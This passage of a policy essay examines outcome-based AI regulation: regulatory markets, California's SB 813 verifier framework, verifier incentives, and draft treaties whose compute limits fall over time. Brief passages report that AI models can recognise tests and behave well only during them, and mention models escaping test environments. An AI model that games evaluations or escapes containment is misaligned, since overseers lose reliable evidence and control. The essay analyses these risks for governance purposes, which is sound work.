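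PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that the problem affected about 42,000 homes, with a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. Many building companies had closed by then, and private certifiers had lost their insurance and left the market. Councils often paid because they were the only defendants left with money. Some owners got nothing because the law barred claims made more than ten years after the building work.

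The performance standard was only part of the cause. One of the authority's published designs, the prescriptive part of the system, had allowed untreated timber, so more prescription of that quality would not have helped. But the code gave inspectors no measurable test of "adequate resistance" for an unfamiliar wall, and a leak might not show for years. The political scientist Peter May concluded in 2003 that the regime had given builders flexibility without making anyone sufficiently accountable for the results.

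Parliament responded with the Building Act 2004, which abolished the authority and ended private certification in its existing form. Officials kept the general requirement to keep water out but wrote a much more detailed accepted design for meeting it. That design scores a house on six features, including its exposure to wind and the width of its eaves, and requires a drained cavity behind many types of cladding at higher scores. New Zealand therefore kept the outcome in the code and added proxies that an inspector could check before a house leaked.

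### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose a version of this approach for AI. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Clark works at Anthropic. They first published the idea in 2019 because they thought governments lacked the skill to turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough, a problem they call the technical deficit.

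Governments have mostly hoped that private standards bodies would supply the missing detail, which Hadfield and Clark think is a mistake. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a business must set objectives such as fairness and assess its effects on human rights, but it decides for itself how to measure either. When standards bodies do fill in the details, they may settle political questions without being elected to do so. Engineers can reasonably decide how to stop a boiler from exploding because everybody shares that goal, but people disagree much more about how much risk to accept in return for a useful model.

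Under the proposal, the government sets the required outcome, as a number or a principle, and licenses several private regulators. Each company must hire one of them. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could then require access to data from the cars and build software that detects dangerous driving before it causes a crash. Companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and convenience. To keep its licence, each regulator must show that its methods achieve the government's outcome, which is meant to stop regulators from competing on how strict they are.

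This arrangement can adapt quickly. If a private regulator's software fails to detect a new kind of dangerous driving, the regulator can replace it the same week, while the accident limit stays the same. Competition might also attract investment in methods that a government department would not develop.

Accident rates suit the scheme because cars crash often enough for officials to measure the rate. Some limits on chatbots are also measurable. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. A regulator can check this quickly. But refusing test questions is itself a proxy for safe behaviour, and developers can train their models on similar questions.

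### What California enacted

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a state framework for private verifiers of AI safety. Its early version resembled a regulatory market more closely than the final law does. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time. Each body would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

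Legislators removed both the standard and the legal protection. They also removed a provision in a mid-2026 version that would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing models. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves it to the Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" and does not define an acceptable level of risk.

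| | Regulatory markets | SB 813, early version | SB 813, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines acceptable risk? | Government | Private bodies, within state minimum requirements for their plans | Nobody |
| Who licenses verifiers? | Government | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers use one? | Yes | No | No |
| What does a good result do in court? | Not part of the basic model | Creates a presumption of reasonable care | Counts as evidence but does not decide the case |

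An applicant must describe the tests and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has qualified staff, can assess risks and is independent of the companies it examines. After designation, a verifier reports every year on its methods and funding. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, and the grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity. But the statute does not require the agency to repeat any of the verifiers' assessments, so the agency could find a missing document more easily than a wrong conclusion.

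The law requires the agency to regularly review its criteria and revise them to reflect new technology and better practices, which it can do without a new statute. This is stronger than SB 53, under which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. But the agency's power covers the qualifications of verifiers, not the safety of models.

Little of this is operating yet. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and its framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. The statute gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements for verifiers. After the summer's hacking incidents, Governor Newsom moved that deadline up to 1 May 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry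 of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing covered audits starting on that date. Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on that law as well.

OpenAI supported both laws. BSA, a software industry association, opposed them and complained during the debate that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. It also wanted policymakers to determine where independent verification was necessary before they built a system to govern verifiers. That order would have avoided creating a framework that no developer is required to use. But if a legislature requires verification before competent verifiers exist, developers must either wait or hire incompetent ones, so there is a case for building a supply of verifiers first.

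California may start to require outside checks. Newsom's order asked for advice on placing verifiers inside large developers' laboratories and having them test a shutdown mechanism for frontier models. The November recommendations would make outside checks compulsory, but the legislature has yet to decide how much risk to allow. Hadfield was one of four outside advisers on the recommendations, according to the Governor of California.

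### Measuring a catastrophe that has not happened

A government can check an accident limit by counting accidents, but it cannot wait for catastrophes and count those. The arithmetic shows how little a clean record proves. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent years of operation is

(1 − p)^n

To be 95% confident that the annual chance of a catastrophe is below p, an observer needs roughly 3/p years of operation without one. For the limit of one in 100,000 suggested at the start of this section, that means 300,000 years. A hundred similar models running side by side would still need 3,000 years, and developers replace their models every few months.

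Offshore operators face the same difficulty, since no platform runs for thousands of years either. They divide an accident into steps and estimate each one. Suppose a platform has one serious gas leak every ten years, 2% of such leaks ignite, and 5% of those fires break into the refuge where the crew shelters. The yearly chance of losing the refuge is

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 years. These numbers are invented, but operators can base real ones on decades of reported leaks and on fire tests of actual walls.

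A developer could try the same for a biological attack by estimating how often people attempt one, how much the model helps them and how often its safeguards fail. But it has far less data for each estimate. Unlike gas, attackers look for the weakest safeguard, so the failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of how often safeguards would fail against a determined attacker. A new model may also change several of the estimates at once.

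A regulator that cannot measure an outcome tends to use something it can measure instead, as New Zealand did when it added a scoring system to its building code. For AI, that might be a score on a test of biological knowledge or the amount of training compute. These proxies go out of date as models approach the maximum score on the tests and training becomes more efficient. The statute may still require an acceptably low risk while officials enforce an old test score.

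Relying on tests also gives companies a reason to perform well only during the tests. American regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. They passed the official test for years, even though the limit was a clear and measurable outcome. The problem is worse with AI models, which can sometimes recognise tests without being programmed to.

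Supporters of outcome-based rules can reply that a proxy is much easier to replace in a safety argument than in a statute. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and other researchers, describes how a developer might argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that monitoring and other controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. Suppose a developer relies on inability in the first year, but its next model can plan a serious cyberattack. The old argument fails, and under the same legal duty the developer must now show that its controls are strong enough or withhold the model. The verifier can also drop a saturated test at once, whereas California would need a new law to change the 10^26 threshold.

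This approach deals well with outdated methods, but it leaves the problem of measurement. Someone must still decide whether a new argument is convincing, and the Nimrod case shows that a long document can persuade people who already expect to be convinced. A regulator would need staff who could challenge the evidence, and better data on the smaller failures that precede large ones, such as models escaping test environments. The HSE has comparable data on gas leaks. Wider incident reporting in California would help supply this data for AI. An AI safety case would then rest partly on observed failures, although estimates of the rarest harms would remain uncertain.

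### Verifiers that compete on leniency

A developer that chooses and pays its own verifier may prefer a lax one. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent this, since a lax verifier would fail to achieve the required outcome and lose its licence. That works if officials can observe the outcome. If the outcome is the absence of a rare catastrophe, officials will usually see no catastrophe whether the verifier is lax or strict.

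Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study what the government could do about this. In their model, a private regulator decides whether to invest in good detection, and AI companies see its choice before deciding whether to take safety seriously. Good detection costs the regulator more than it earns, so without government money regulators choose not to invest in it. Paying every regulator the same amount doesn't change that choice, because regulators receive the money whether or not they invest.

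Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch would not reward good regulators, because companies that face a good regulator behave safely and leave it nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues instead recommend always paying regulators, except when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. The two schemes give different results in a simplified version of their model, where the payment is 2, good detection costs 1, and companies behave safely under a good regulator and unsafely under a bad one.

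| Government's payment | Good regulator earns | Bad regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to everyone | 1 | 2 |
| 2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 2 unless it missed a danger, and the government always finds out | 1 | 0 |
| The same, but the government finds out a quarter of the time | 1 | 1.5 |

In this version, a verifier gains from good detection only if the payment multiplied by the government's chance of discovering a missed danger is greater than the cost of good detection, so a government that rarely discovers mistakes would have to pay a great deal. Private verifiers therefore do not remove the need for expert officials, as Bova and colleagues say. Their model also assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, while a real market for checking the most advanced models might have only a handful of each, so losing one large customer could ruin a verifier.

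A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more direct evidence. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reported that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories then reduced their pollution.

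SB 813 deals with only part of this problem. A verifier may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different verifier the next year, which was also the danger in Gujarat. The state could have a second team repeat a sample of assessments, although this would be harder than repeating smoke measurements because the team would need access to the model and might reasonably reach a different judgment.

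AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, rather than letting developers choose their own (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act*, 2026). It would define large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for frontier AI. The bill therefore still needs a trigger to decide who must admit the evaluators, and this one would miss a small developer that reached a dangerous ability while spending less than that.

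## Draft treaties whose compute limits are meant to fall

Several groups have drafted international agreements to keep anyone from building a dangerous model. Such an agreement fails if it misses even one small developer with such a model, whereas a state law would still cover the others. The drafts would ban training above a set number of operations, and that number would have to fall over time.

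American export limits on computers mostly rose, because there was little point in denying rivals machines they could get anyway. A treaty meant to keep anyone from developing AI with a certain ability has to lower its limit as training methods improve. If developers can reach that ability with a tenth of the compute, the limit has to be a tenth as high. Cheaper chips don't justify raising it, because they let more people afford the forbidden training run.

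### What the proposals would ban

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing such agreements. Four focus on verification and leave the compute limit open. The other four are the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025); the "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and others); and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

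| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on a cluster's speed, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | Monitored above 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100 chips) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None |
| Miotti and others | 10^27 | 10^25, and for modifications that add ability | Licensed above 10^17, banned above 10^19 |
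| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licensed above 10^18, banned above 10^20 |

The speed limits give inspectors time to catch cheating. A cluster running at 10^19 operations per second needs more than three years to reach 10^27 operations, so anyone cheating would have to hide it for that long. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second, reaching the same total takes about four months.

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, that would take three years. A ban at 10^27 would not have stopped the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. The two proposals with that ban would have to rely mainly on their licence requirement at 10^25.

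### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would plausibly cause human extinction if developers built it before learning how to control it. Their draft would halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

The ban starts at 10^24 operations, below the 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must first submit the code and data for review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The run may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

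A separate limit of 10^23 operations applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone can download many of them. An agreement cannot recall those copies, but it can forbid large improvements to them. Without this limit, developers could keep making gains like the one from GPT-4o to o1, which have the same pretraining loss.

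The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be housed in a monitored facility. By the drafters' estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they limit operations instead. They call their numbers guesses. They chose 10^24 operations because they expected models below it to be safe with the methods of the time, and to leave a margin for better methods. Nobody knows how large that margin is. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations, the margin is a hundredfold, and better methods would use it up in about four years at a threefold yearly gain or two years at a tenfold gain. If the ability takes only 2 × 10^24, a tenfold yearly gain would use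 up the margin in under four months.

### Who may lower the limit

The draft makes a technical body, led by a director-general, responsible for keeping the limits current. This body can test models trained in the monitored range to learn what a given amount of compute now achieves. An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would sit above it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the original numbers partly to help negotiators who might later change them.

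If waiting would be a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundary of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either member can veto it.

Suppose testers find that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations can do most of an AI researcher's job. The director-general could lower the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 that day, whereas a change to the European threshold usually takes at least three months to allow time for objections. But if China refused to confirm the cut, the limit would return to 10^24 a month later, even though both governments would know that models below it were dangerous. American inspectors could still limit the damage by refusing to approve individual training runs in the monitored range.

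Scher and colleagues favour consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also makes a limit that has become too high just as hard to lower. Since they expect methods to improve, they could have let an emergency reduction stand until both members agreed to reverse it, though governments might be less willing to sign such a treaty.

Lowering the ban would also require a lower limit on unmonitored clusters. If the ban started at 10^23 operations, 16 H100s could finish a forbidden run in 73 days. For that run to take two years again, the technical body would have to start monitoring at one or two chips.

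### Why the draft also restricts research

The draft therefore tries to slow the improvement in methods itself. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training across scattered unmonitored sites, or produce better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

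These restrictions are a response both to steady progress and to occasional jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. They also worry that some approach other than deep learning might need far less compute.

Compute limits alone would not prevent such research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and the draft leaves twice that amount unmonitored. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

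But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements save more compute in larger runs. Scher (2026) accepts both points in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A cap would therefore make it harder to prove that an idea works at full scale, though not to come up with the idea.

Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold margin would last about 42 years instead of four at the threefold rate, or 20 years instead of two at the tenfold rate. Progress would probably slow less than that, because researchers at rival companies now duplicate much of each other's work. Even so, the estimate shows why the drafters consider research limits essential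 to a halt that lasts decades.

### How compute limits could stop working

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that continued algorithmic progress would probably make compute-based governance infeasible at some point. The argument's premise is that training a catastrophically dangerous model takes less and less compute. This assumes that the trend measured on general benchmarks also holds for dangerous abilities and will not soon reach a floor. Scher and colleagues doubt that a floor is near, because humans learn from far less data than today's models do.

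Governments would then have to lower the limit to keep such models illegal, which assumes they can tell when to act. Barnett thinks there may be no clear warning, and so recommends acting early. A late reduction would help much less, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no developer can prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy.

A lower limit also means monitoring smaller clusters. The argument assumes that governments can't find all of these, and Koopmanschap and Barten provide some support for this. They judge that sites with around 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones quickly become hard to tell from ordinary buildings. That figure comes from one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

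In the last step, a dangerous model needs so little compute that someone can train it on a single consumer graphics chip. This step assumes that research restrictions have failed to stop the decline in required compute before then.

For a hypothetical ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today, the table gives a rough estimate of how long it would be before a hidden cluster could do the training within a year. The estimates use the drafters' assumptions about chip speed.

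| Hidden cluster | Operations in a year | Wait at a threefold yearly gain | Wait at a tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 × 10^26 | None | None |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 × 10^25 | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 100 H100s | 3 × 10^24 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 H100s | 5 × 10^23 | 4.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 1 H100 | 3 × 10^22 | 7.3 years | 3.5 years |

Better chips would shorten these times. The times would be longer if small clusters lacked the memory for the job or if methods improved more slowly for small runs. The argument therefore supports the direction of change better than it supports any particular date.

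Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but classifies a government's refusal to accept inspections as reversible. The paper recommends steps that would keep a halt possible, such as tracking AI chips and keeping their production concentrated among a few producers, but it doesn't call for an immediate halt.

### Defining the forbidden research

The draft bans some research, but its wording leaves much of the boundary open to interpretation. Suppose a weather scientist finds a faster way to adjust a model's parameters during training. The purpose is permitted, but the method might also make a general-purpose model much cheaper to train, and the scientist may not know this until someone tries it. Under the draft, a division of the technical body would answer researchers' questions and could change the boundary. Scher's later paper lists 28 possible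 ways to check compliance but leaves open which research to ban.

Restricting research could do great harm to science. Scher and colleagues concede that it is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to cause negligible harm outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. As precedents, they cite a 1946 American law that made nuclear weapons data secret by default, and the guidelines biologists adopted against certain genetic experiments after a 1975 conference at Asilomar. Neither precedent is very close, because the Asilomar guidelines were voluntary and building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials as well as knowledge.

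Enforcement would be easier while few people can do frontier research. Scher puts the number at perhaps tens of thousands, whom governments could interview or protect as whistleblowers. But AI systems already do a growing share of this research, and anyone with a copy of a capable model could run more such systems. Scher argues that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but acknowledges that small models on home computers would be much harder to find.

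Other proposals avoid a general ban on research. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, is a US–China deal that would forbid rapid acceleration driven by automated AI research. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would also make public the training methods used in frontier data centres. This would help outsiders check safety, but it would also spread the most efficient methods to everyone, so a compute limit might have to fall faster.

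For domestic use, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests limiting how companies divide their compute. A company might have to use at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety work that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Because these limits are shares, the government wouldn't have to estimate how many operations are dangerous. But the same 5% produces more progress as methods improve, so the government would adjust the shares using measurements of models' abilities. Those measurements depend on benchmarks that soon saturate.

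### Ordinary computers and unwilling states

If the limit keeps falling, governments will eventually have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues agree that this would be wrong, and they aren't sure it would be possible. They present this problem as a reason to restrict research, since slower progress would keep the limit above the level of ordinary computers. Without either research restrictions or monitoring of home computers, a compute treaty may work only for some years.

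States might also refuse to let a technical body change their obligations. The draft gives the United States and China a veto each, but the council can amend the treaty without other countries' consent, and any of them that withdraw must give up their large chip clusters or make them inoperable. Scher and colleagues reply that the council could admit more members, and that access to AI chips would give countries a reason to join.

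Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they saw no other way to avoid a catastrophe. Washington and Moscow accepted close monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. But Ansari found that the hardware mechanisms a treaty would most need are also the least mature.

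The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, shows that states can accept limits that fall. It first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without a new round of ratification. Governments found tighter limits easier to accept because companies were developing substitutes for CFCs. A country that accepted a lower compute limit would have no substitute for the models it gave up.
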